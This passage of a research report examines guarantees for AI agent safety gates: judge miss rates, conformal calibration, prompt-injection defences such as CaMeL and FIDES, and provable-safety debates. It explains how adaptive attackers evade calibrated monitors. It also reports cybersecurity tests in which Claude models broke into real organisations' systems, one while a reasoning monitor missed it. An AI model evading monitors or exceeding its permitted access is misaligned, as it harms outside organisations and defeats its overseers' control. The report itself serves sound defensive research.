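| Agent-C, asking again | rules and a solver | request for another call | 36.5% |
| Agent-C, full version | rules and a solver | changes to the call as the model writes it | 42.1% |

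The biggest difference is between the judge and the fixed rules, even though the agent received only an error message in both cases. DynaGuard raised the share of runs without a violation from 23% to 69%, but few of those runs completed the task. Sah and colleagues also used a language model as the verifier, so the verifier's mistakes may explain much of their result.

How a system responds after blocking an action also seems to matter. Agent-C's full version did better than asking the model again, by 5.6 percentage points on the shop tasks and 2.5 on the airline tasks. But a more elaborate response does not always do better. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, AgentSpec's simple blocking scored 38.7%, compared with 35.8% for Agent-C.

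The studies also define violations differently. Kamath and colleagues measure compliance with the same formal rules that Agent-C enforces, so a sound gate should score 100%. Sah and colleagues' script counts violations that their verifier's instructions do not cover, and Agent-C might do worse if measured that way.

The agent's ability also matters. GPT-5 completed 71.0% of the shop tasks within the rules without a gate, so it had less to gain than a weak model, but it was also better able to use the feedback. Size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because Agent-C helped Qwen3-8B far more than GPT-5. The simulated customers may also have contributed, since a customer who gives confused answers can make a task impossible to finish safely. Sah and colleagues simulated customers with a 7-billion-parameter model, while Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

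Guidance works only if the agent follows it. MENTOR's written suggestions sometimes failed to help Llama 3.1, the weakest model in the study. A stronger version, which makes the recommended calls more likely as the model writes, raised Llama 3.1's results from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. Neither version can guide an agent away from harm that no rule mentions. If MENTOR had only rules P1, P2 and P3, it would still let the payment assistant send the rival's quote.

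## Guarantees when attackers adapt

The payment assistant sent the rival's quote to the printing company by mistake. An attacker could try to cause the same leak by planting text in an email the assistant reads. Tests of a defence against such prompt injection are hard to interpret because the attacker may be adaptive, meaning they know the defence and choose inputs in response to it.

A proof that no input of a given kind can cause a particular violation covers even inputs of that kind that nobody has thought of yet, whereas testing a defence covers only the attacks that were tried.

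A model that resists every attack in a benchmark may still fail against attackers who adapt. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a benchmark in which several agents share office, banking, chat and travel tasks, and tested five language models on 949 combinations of a task and an attack. With no added defence, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. If future attacks were drawn at random from the same collection, fewer than 0.4% would probably succeed against GPT-5.5. But adaptive attackers do not draw from that collection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might work. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that published defences that train a model to resist injections, or use a classifier to detect them, remain vulnerable to sophisticated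 attacks.

A gate that keeps exact totals supports the stronger claim for P2, because nothing the assistant reads can change those totals. The claim needs a different argument if the gate depends on a judge.

### A judge's errors over a whole task

Suppose a judge misses 1% of violations and its errors are independent. The chance that it catches all of 50 violating actions is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 39%. For a miss rate β and H violating steps, the formula is:

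chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − β)^H

| Violating steps | Judge misses 1% | Judge misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

Ordinary agents rarely propose a violation at every step, so Ray also gives a formula for the case where each step is a violation with probability q. It replaces β with qβ. If one step in ten is a violation, a judge that misses 1% of violations lets at least one through in about 5% of 50-step runs. An attacker who can influence the agent raises q. Even if the judge works just as well, this moves the risk back towards 39%, the figure for runs where every step is a violation.

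If a judge always gives the same answer to the same text, repeating a rejected action won't help an attacker, but a text that gets past the judge once will get past it every time. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a monitor correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%.

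### Calibrating a judge on known violations

Ray sets a judge's threshold from known violations using conformal risk control, which gives a guarantee without assuming anything about how good the judge is. With 399 known violations, the developer sets the threshold at the lowest risk score among them, so the gate would have blocked all 399.

The gate misses a new violation only if that violation scores lower than all the known ones. If the new violation is like the known ones, each of the 400 violations, including the new one, is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 400, or 0.25%. Over a 20-step run, this per-step limit keeps the total risk to at most 5%.

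The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 400 scores is equally likely. The guarantee holds even with a poor judge, but such a judge gives some violations very low scores, which lowers the threshold until the gate blocks almost everything.

Ray also describes a version that calibrates on whole runs. The developer finds the lowest-scoring violation in each of 19 recorded runs and sets the threshold at the lowest of those scores. A new run then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of containing a violation below the threshold. This meets the same 5% target with far fewer examples, but it assumes that whole runs are exchangeable. That assumption is harder to justify, partly because a gate that blocks actions changes the rest of the run.

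### Warnings based on recorded runs

A monitor can also estimate whether a run is likely to go wrong and intervene before it does. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor and tested it on household tasks and simulated driving. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

1. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state.
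2. A program counts how often each state follows each other state in recorded runs. In the example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, or about 17%.
3. These frequencies define a Markov chain, and a model checker calculates the probability of staying safe from each state.
4. While the robot works, the monitor looks up the probability for the current state. If it is below a threshold, the monitor intervenes.

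In one case, the robot planned to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The estimated probability of staying safe was 0.86, below the required 0.9, so the monitor added a warning to the agent's prompt. The language model can ignore this warning.

In the household tests, warnings reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 40.6% to 14.1%, but task completion also fell, from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead of warning it reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks.

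With enough recorded runs, the method can also guarantee, with at least 95% confidence, that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The number of runs needed ranges from 185 to about 100,000, depending on the task and the strength of the guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 per scenario to test whether the warnings were useful with limited data.

Even with enough runs, the guarantee assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each move remains as likely as it was in the recordings. ProbGuard does not update its frequencies after deployment. Dantas and colleagues describe run-time monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

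### Why adaptation breaks these assumptions

Conformal risk control assumes that a new violation is exchangeable with the violations used for calibration. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by choosing a violation for its low score. Suppose the calibrated judge misses exactly 0.25% of violations, and an attacker can compare the scores of 1,000 possible violations and use the one with the lowest. If the scores are independent, the chance that this violation falls below the judge's threshold and is missed is 1 − 0.9975^1000, or about 92%.

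The calibration is still correct for a violation picked at random, but the theorem doesn't apply to the lowest of 1,000 scores, because that score is not exchangeable with 399 ordinary ones. Adding the new attacks to the calibration set helps against attackers who repeat them, but the next attacker can adapt to the new threshold.

An attacker can violate ProbGuard's assumptions without knowing its threshold. Suppose a monitor for the payment assistant has recorded 1,000 visits to the state "inbox read, access on", and the assistant broke a rule immediately after 10 of them, so the monitor estimates a 1% risk. If an email with planted text raises the true risk to 60%, the estimate stays at 1%, because the state does not record what the email contained. Recording more ordinary runs would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not move it toward 60%.

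If the developer added another fact to the state, such as "the inbox contains planted instructions", the monitor would need a judge to recognise those instructions, and an attacker could adapt to that judge.

### A bound on the added risk

Ray calculates how much a calibrated gate can lose to an adaptive attacker. The attacker knows the threshold and how the judge scores actions, and can respond to what happens at each step. It can change the text the judge sees, but only within a budget, such as a maximum number of added tokens. The proposed action and its effects stay the same.

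Let δ be the risk per run that the developer accepted during calibration, H the number of steps, and η the largest increase in the judge's miss rate that any change within the budget can cause. Then:

risk per run ≤ δ + Hη

If the sum is more than 1, the bound is simply 1.

The proof adds up the risk at each step. Calibration limits the average miss rate to δ/H, the attacker adds at most η, and the chance of a miss somewhere in the run is at most H times the total. With δ = 0.05, H = 20 and η = 0.02, the limit rises from 0.25% to 2.25% per step, and the bound for the run is:

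0.05 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.45

An attacker who raises the miss rate at each of 20 steps from 0.25% to 2.25% can raise the guaranteed limit from 5% to 45%. The real risk can come close to this limit. If all 20 steps are violations and the misses are independent, at least one violation gets through in about 37% of runs.

The developer can restore the 5% target by calibrating more strictly if η is less than δ/H, which is 0.25% here. If η were 0.1%, the developer would calibrate each step to 0.15%. This would require at least 666 known violations instead of 399, and the gate would probably block more harmless actions.

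It is hard to prove that η is so small. Ray tested 11 judges by making one small, fixed change to their input text. Miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. Ray used 35 written examples and a single threshold, so these figures are not values of η for the formula, but they give little reason to expect a tiny η. With 20 steps and δ at 0.05, the bound reaches 1, and so guarantees nothing, once η is 4.75%.

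Tests can establish a lower bound on η, but the guarantee needs an upper bound. Proving one for a language-model judge would mean verifying a large neural network for every permitted change to its input, which is far beyond current verifiers.

Stricter thresholds eventually stop helping. If an attacker can give violations any score that harmless actions receive, a gate that uses only the score has to block every harmless action to be sure of catching every violation.

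### Keeping planted text out of the plan

Other defences limit what a language model can do if planted text fools it. They build on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model plans without reading untrusted data and a second reads that data but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) turns this design into a working system. Its planning model writes a short program, and an interpreter runs it while tracking where each piece of data came from.

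*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-line example program. In a slightly adapted version, the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in a team channel's messages and email him "Meeting at 3pm".

1. The planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program that reads the messages, extracts Bob's address from them, and sends the email to that address.
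2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the messages in a variable. It records that they came from the channel and who may read them. The planning model never receives them.
3. For the second line, the interpreter passes the messages to the reading model, which has to return an email address. The interpreter stores the answer with a note that it came from the messages.
4. Before running the third line, the interpreter calls the policy for the email tool. This is an ordinary function that examines the proposed call and the origin of each argument, then allows or denies the call.

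Suppose one of the messages contains a planted instruction to send out the user's files. The planning model never receives it, and the program has no step that opens files. The instruction may change the reading model's output, but that output can only be an address. So the attacker can change who receives "Meeting at 3pm", but cannot make the assistant send anything else.

The policy then determines whether the email is sent. A rule that every recipient's address must come from a trusted source would block the attacker's address, but it would also block Bob's real address, because both came from the same untrusted messages. The user could avoid this by giving Bob's address in the request, or the program could look it up in a contact list that the company trusts.

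CaMeL detects this problem only at the last step, after it has read the messages and queried the second model. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the program into a finite model and checks it with a model checker before any tool runs. If a path breaks the rule about recipients, the planning model receives that path as a counterexample and can try to repair the program.

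### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When an agent combines data, the result gets the more restrictive labels. Text based on both a trusted and an untrusted source is untrusted. As in ChainCaps, a summary of several documents may go only to people allowed to read all of them.

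FIDES checks tool calls against two basic rules. The agent may take an action with serious consequences only if untrusted data did not influence the decision, and it may send data only to people listed as readers on the data's label. The second rule would have stopped the leak of the rival's quote, provided the quote's label listed only the user as a reader.

CaMeL's planning model writes its whole program in advance, but a FIDES agent chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides the data in a variable and gives the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. The agent can also open the variable, but then its whole conversation counts as untrusted, and FIDES blocks any later action that requires trust.

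Sometimes the agent needs only a small piece of information. For example, to find out whether an email requests a meeting, it can ask a separate model that must answer yes or no. Planted text can make the answer wrong, but a single yes or no cannot carry an instruction. A company may therefore decide to let the agent act on these answers.

### What these designs prove

CaMeL guarantees that an agent's tool calls follow a program written using only trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. This guarantee holds for any planted text, even if the attacker knows exactly how CaMeL works, because it does not depend on recognising attacks.

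CaMeL's guarantee depends on its interpreter. Nikolaou and colleagues report that CaMeL's creators named its lack of formality as a limitation. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, later work by Garby, Gordon and Sands found that the interpreter can miss some dependencies. A variable whose value depends on an untrusted condition may keep its trusted label, and a policy would then rely on the wrong label.

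Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES has a property called explicit secrecy. If two situations differ only in their secret data, any sequence of steps that the agent could carry out has the same publicly visible effects in both. The agent therefore never copies secret data directly to a place where outsiders can read it.

The proof does not cover information that leaks through the choice of steps. Suppose the assistant sends a supplier an order every Friday but skips one after reading a confidential budget. The supplier might infer that the budget was cut. Timing can also reveal information. A stronger property, noninterference, rules out leaks through the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because an agent that had read any secret could take almost no action that outsiders might observe.

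CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together, even if it holds for each agent separately. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent treats the request as coming from its user. If the request contains text from an untrusted document, the second agent's planning model treats that text as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in essentially any such group with a tool that returns untrusted data.

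The new method sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter refuses any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output, and the second agent receives the data in variables that its planning model cannot read. Across the five language models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with the new method. The zero is only a test result. The argument that untrusted text has no route into an agent's instructions is stronger evidence, because it applies equally to attacks outside the benchmark.

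### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Averaged across task groups and weighted by group size, GPT-4o's completion rate was about 82% with no defence and 52% with FIDES. A standard agent under similar security checks completed 41%, and their statement that FIDES completes more tasks is based on this comparison. With FIDES, the stronger reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o, for example completing 68% of the travel tasks compared with 41%.

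In the multi-agent tests, CaMeL reduced success on industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. Separating instructions from data between agents reduced success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no security policies in these tests, so the figures reflect only the loss from fixing the program in advance.

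Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before reading any data. If a result showed that the task needed an extra step, the program could not add one. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for different dates, which the program treated as if it were for the requested ones.

The security rules directly cause some failures. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. If the file is untrusted, FIDES blocks the payment, even when the file is genuine.

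Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing FIDES with an undefended agent overstates FIDES's drawbacks, because companies usually require a person to approve an undefended agent's risky actions and the tests leave out that work. Their own system tells the agent about the labels and rules so it can plan around them. Without human help, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and when people could help, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions.

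### What remains exposed

Planted text can still change the content of a permitted action. If a user asks for a summary of recent emails, one of them may cause the reading model to return an empty summary. FIDES still sends it, because the user asked for a summary and the recipient may read it. Similarly, a payment assistant running on CaMeL could follow its program exactly and pay the amount on a false invoice. A gate that enforces P2 would limit the loss to $500 per recipient each day, but it could not identify the invoice as false.

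The number of successful attacks on FIDES depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three, but Costa and colleagues reviewed them by hand and counted none, partly because their policy allowed some of the actions. They tested FIDES against only one fixed method of attack.

Labels can also be wrong. In these tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of the fields that attacks will use in its own systems. If it marks a shared document as trusted when an outsider can edit it, the outsider's text can influence every action that requires trusted data.

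Policies are hard to write because the right permissions depend on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but its conversation may already contain untrusted text. Starting a new conversation is safer, but the agent loses what it has learned. A language model that writes a new policy for each task can make the same translation errors as with any other rule.

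Users can also weaken the protection. In the system by Kolluri and colleagues, a user can declare a piece of untrusted data safe. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email safe once instead of approving each job. But if the user overlooks planted text in the email, the agent treats that text as trusted and may carry out all ten jobs without asking again.

### What a security claim should state

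A security claim should state what the attacker knows about the defence, what they can change, and how much they can change or how often they can try. The number of attempts matters even when the risk per run is small. If each run independently carries a 5% risk, the chance of at least one successful attack in 100 runs is over 99%.

For gates that use a judge, Ray also wants developers to report the target rates for missed violations and wrongly blocked actions, the examples they used for calibration, and whether the agent can tell when the gate has blocked it. Developers also need to run enough tests to support any failure rate they measure.

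Claims also need a period of validity. A company may replace the model behind its judge, connect a new tool, or let the assistant delegate work to another agent. Any of these changes can invalidate the evidence while the rules stay the same. For the payment assistant, the two approaches would lead to claims like these:

| | Gate with a calibrated judge | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | at most a 5% chance per 20-step run that a violation gets through | untrusted text cannot add a tool call to the program |
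| Attacker's knowledge | may include the judge and its threshold, if the developer has proved a limit on η | may include the whole design |
| Attacker's access | the text that the judge reads | anything the tools return, but not the user's request, the tool descriptions or the interpreter |
| Attacker's budget | a fixed number of added tokens, and a stated number of runs | any amount of text and any number of attempts |
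| Valid until | the judge, the tools or the kinds of violation change | the interpreter changes, a tool's description comes from an untrusted source, or another agent joins |

Without a proven limit on η, the 5% claim applies only if nobody tailors inputs to the judge, which is not a safe assumption for an assistant that reads email from strangers.

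## The assumptions a proof makes about the world

A proof of A, M ⊨ φ gives no information about the running system if one of the assumptions in A is false. The weakest assumptions are often in the environment model, because engineers can read a gate's code but have to find out how the rest of the world behaves.

Suppose engineers want to measure how well an AI model can break into computers. They put it on a small network of dummy machines and argue that the test is safe:

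1. An action can affect only machines that a connection reaches.
2. Every connection from the model's machine leads to a dummy machine.
3. Therefore, nothing the model does can affect anyone outside.

The argument is valid and applies to every model, however capable or badly behaved. But one open internet connection makes step 2 false, and the argument then no longer supports its conclusion.

### Tests with an open connection

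In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had relied on an informal argument based on the assumption that the test machines had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. A machine-checked proof based on the same assumption would have failed in the same way.

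The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests discovered the open connections until July. A false assumption can go unnoticed this long because it causes no problems until an agent does something that depends on it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that staff could have exposed the problem sooner by testing every path to the internet before the runs began, monitoring the logs in real time, or reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. For the September assessment, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

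| Monitor | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions during a run | catch this behaviour reliably |
| Filters for cyberattacks that protect a released model, Claude Fable 5 | would have blocked all three |
| Filters for dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product | would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | would have missed one |

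The cyberattack filters would have stopped the attacks without revealing the open connection. Anthropic had also switched them off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

The last monitor failed because it relied on the agent's account. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, so the monitor treated the harm as not real. A program that checks the network for outside connections doesn't rely on what the agent writes.

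The models had also been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and they tended to dismiss evidence against this false assumption. One model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was a replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results one at a time, without the earlier conversation, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. An agent's own judgement is therefore a poor check on the environment model. A proof that an agent never does anything it believes to be harmful, like those of Dennis and colleagues, would have offered little protection here.

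Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). In a proof, the claim belongs to the assumptions, A, and the instruction to the property being proved, φ. If the connection turns out to be open, the claim is false and forbids nothing, but the instruction still applies.

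Partners should also confirm that each task can be solved. In two of the incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and looked for others, so the assumption that the target was available also failed.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Some researchers want to make such assumptions explicit for AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee made from three parts:

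- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a procedure that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that anyone can audit.

The first two parts correspond to A and φ. The proposal is more ambitious than most of the work on agents so far. A proof about a gate concerns which actions get through, while Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what happens afterwards, such as whether anyone gets hurt. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

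The AI system can remain a black box. If the verifier can show that a proposed action is acceptable according to the world model, it doesn't matter how the system came up with the action.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give enough confidence, because test results apply only to conditions like those in the test. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

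They sort world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the code |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | a learned collection of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
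| 4 | models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

One system can mix levels. For the payment assistant, the proof of P2, the daily cap on transfers to each recipient, is close to Level 5 for suppliers, because it holds no matter what they write. The proof still needs a model of the transfer tool.

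A world model should also express two kinds of uncertainty. Under Bayesian uncertainty, each possibility has a probability. Knightian uncertainty applies when there is no good basis for probabilities, so the guarantee has to hold for every possibility in a set.

Suppose there are two models of the transfer tool. In one, a run has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the cap, and in the other, where retries can pay twice, the chance is 20%. If the developer has good reason to give the first model a probability of 95%, the overall risk is:

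0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

If the developer has no basis for that 95%, the only safe figure to report is 20%.

### The stronger case for provable safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that provable safety is the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at any task. They distinguish a world where AGI merely turns out to be safe from one where people are extremely confident beforehand that it will be.

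The argument for requiring safety proofs from AI systems assumes that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems. If that is true, people can define exactly which actions to allow, and require even an AI system that nobody understands to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. The AI system then has to do the hard work of finding the proof.

In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives a small example in which a neural network learned to add numbers and an automated method turned what it had learned into a Python program. The researchers then used the verifier Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the network's training data. Tegmark concludes that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them are.

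Addition has an exact definition, so this proof needs almost no model of the world. It is evidence that researchers can sometimes extract and verify what a network has learned, but it doesn't support the claim that social systems can be modelled precisely.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest public test of these ideas covered in this report. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple was its first director.

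The original plan was to use advanced AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. They have since changed most of this plan.

In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had cancelled a planned machine-learning project because Dalrymple expected many of the AI capabilities it was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the project to tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects continue to their planned end.

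Nora Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), she judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers to be less likely than before. The programme now has two parts: an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models and proofs, and applications of the toolkit, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is providing £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

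ARIA's programme has moved towards software, where environment models are easiest to write. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, not to the difficulty of modelling physical systems. Ammann still wants to extend the tools to energy grids, supply chains and medical devices, but the programme has not yet shown that the original approach works for them.

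### Can anyone model the world accurately enough?

The most detailed objection is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), which argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physical and social systems have no symbolic description accurate enough to support strong guarantees.

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain internal bugs would not make its software fail. The proofs did not cover the landing itself or the effects of a transistor failure. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. If verification had removed all of that risk and changed nothing else, about 40% of missions would still have failed.

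Biology is harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot produce anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds adds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown.

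Even a perfect model needs data about the starting state. Dickson cites a project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

A proof also has to describe the right machine. A buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser on any computer, but the check doesn't show that the machine on the bench has the same circuits as the one the proof describes. The same problem affects a chatbot on a company's server, where the user cannot see which program is running. Ammann lists this as an open problem for the ARIA programme.

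*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on today's physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This reply answers Goertzel better than it answers Dickson, whose examples are of failures caused by missing detail and data.

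Dalrymple and colleagues offer two general replies. The first is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, as the open internet connections show. But writing them down doesn't make them accurate, and a long proof may give people more confidence in them than they deserve.

The second reply is that if an AI system is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, its world must be predictable, so accurate models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. The AI system's predictions may also be encoded in a neural network that people cannot audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability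 in models of human behaviour.

### Models that allow for more than one world

A proof that covers every possibility that matters doesn't need an exact prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with a set of possible behaviours, so that the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

The same approach would have helped with the cybersecurity tests. If the engineers had assumed that the internet connection might be open or closed, the proof would have failed, with a counterexample in which the model contacts an outside machine. They would then have needed a second barrier, such as a gate that blocks outgoing requests.

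With two barriers, the proof holds as long as one of them works. If each fails in 1 test out of 100 and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 test out of 10,000. But if the same team sets up both and misunderstands which machines belong to the test, the failures are not independent, and both could fail in close to 1 test out of 100.

A proof can't establish anything useful if its model of the world allows too many behaviours. If the payment assistant's model lets the bank carry out each transfer any number of times, for example, no spending cap can be proved. The modeller has to rule out some behaviours, and the proof is only as reliable as the evidence that those behaviours won't happen.

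Probabilities can express the remaining doubt. Suppose the world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. A plan that is safe according to the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

Here n is the number of steps. As with an agent's own errors, even a small ε makes the guarantee weak when n is large.

The formula is simple, but ε is difficult to find. Anthropic's staff did not know about the misconfiguration, so they had no measured error rate to use. Engineers can estimate how often a familiar component fails, but the chance that they have misunderstood the whole set-up is much harder to estimate.

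The disagreement is partly about what counts as a guarantee. Dickson accepts that models can produce useful estimates but objects to calling those estimates proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues include probability bounds in their definition, so a well-supported estimate of a maximum failure rate could qualify. Under that definition, Dickson's examples are mainly evidence against Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that the relevant systems can be modelled precisely.

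### Narrower claims and monitored assumptions

Another reply is to prove a weaker claim. A commenter on Dickson's post argues that Dickson attacks an unnecessarily ambitious version of the DNA proposal. One can prove that a machine never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens, rather than that a sequence is harmless to people. This requires a model of the machine and an exact definition of what counts as a match to the list, but no model of the human body.

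The narrower guarantee doesn't cover a new virus that isn't on the list, and it still holds only if the machine matches its description. But it would block a known route to serious harm, and engineers could realistically check its assumptions.

Developers can also check assumptions while the system runs. Ammann proposes tools that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment and warn people when the two disagree. This works well for an assumption such as "there is no internet connection", because a single reply from an outside machine disproves it, and a monitor could then stop the run at once. It would be even better if developers tried to connect before the run, since the agent's first outside request may already do damage.

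For the payment assistant, a monitor could compare the gate's running totals with the bank's statement after every transfer. If the bank had paid $300 twice and the gate had recorded it once, the monitor would detect the difference and stop further payments. It could not recover the extra $300, so the cap might already be broken, but it would prevent a repeat of the error.

Some assumptions are hard to monitor because the evidence arrives too late. If a proof assumes that a new drug has no effects that first appear after ten years, no observation in the first year can refute it. Monitoring therefore suits software and machines with quick feedback better than the biological and social risks that Dickson discusses.

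### What AI theorem provers change

When Dalrymple and Dickson wrote in 2024, finding a proof was itself a major obstacle. Ammann notes that the work needed for a proof has historically grown steeply with the size of the system. AI has since become far better at finding proofs.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by an internal model. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that 127 of the papers came with code that a computer can check.

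One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. OpenAI also supplied a version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Lean can check such a proof before anyone understands it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with other experts, according to *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026).

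Proof length is also less of a barrier. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others shortened the Lean proof to 300,000 lines, and then to 76,000.

AI systems that write proofs could make it much easier to prove that a program meets a specification. A company could ask an AI system to prove that the actual code of its payment gate keeps correct totals, and to produce a new proof after every update. Nobody would have to trust the AI system, because a small checker would verify each proof.

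AI can also search for certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. Ammann's main example is the Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a physical system. If the number falls whenever the system is away from its target state, the system settles there. An AI system can propose such a function for a power grid, and a checker can use the equations for the grid to test whether the number falls as required.

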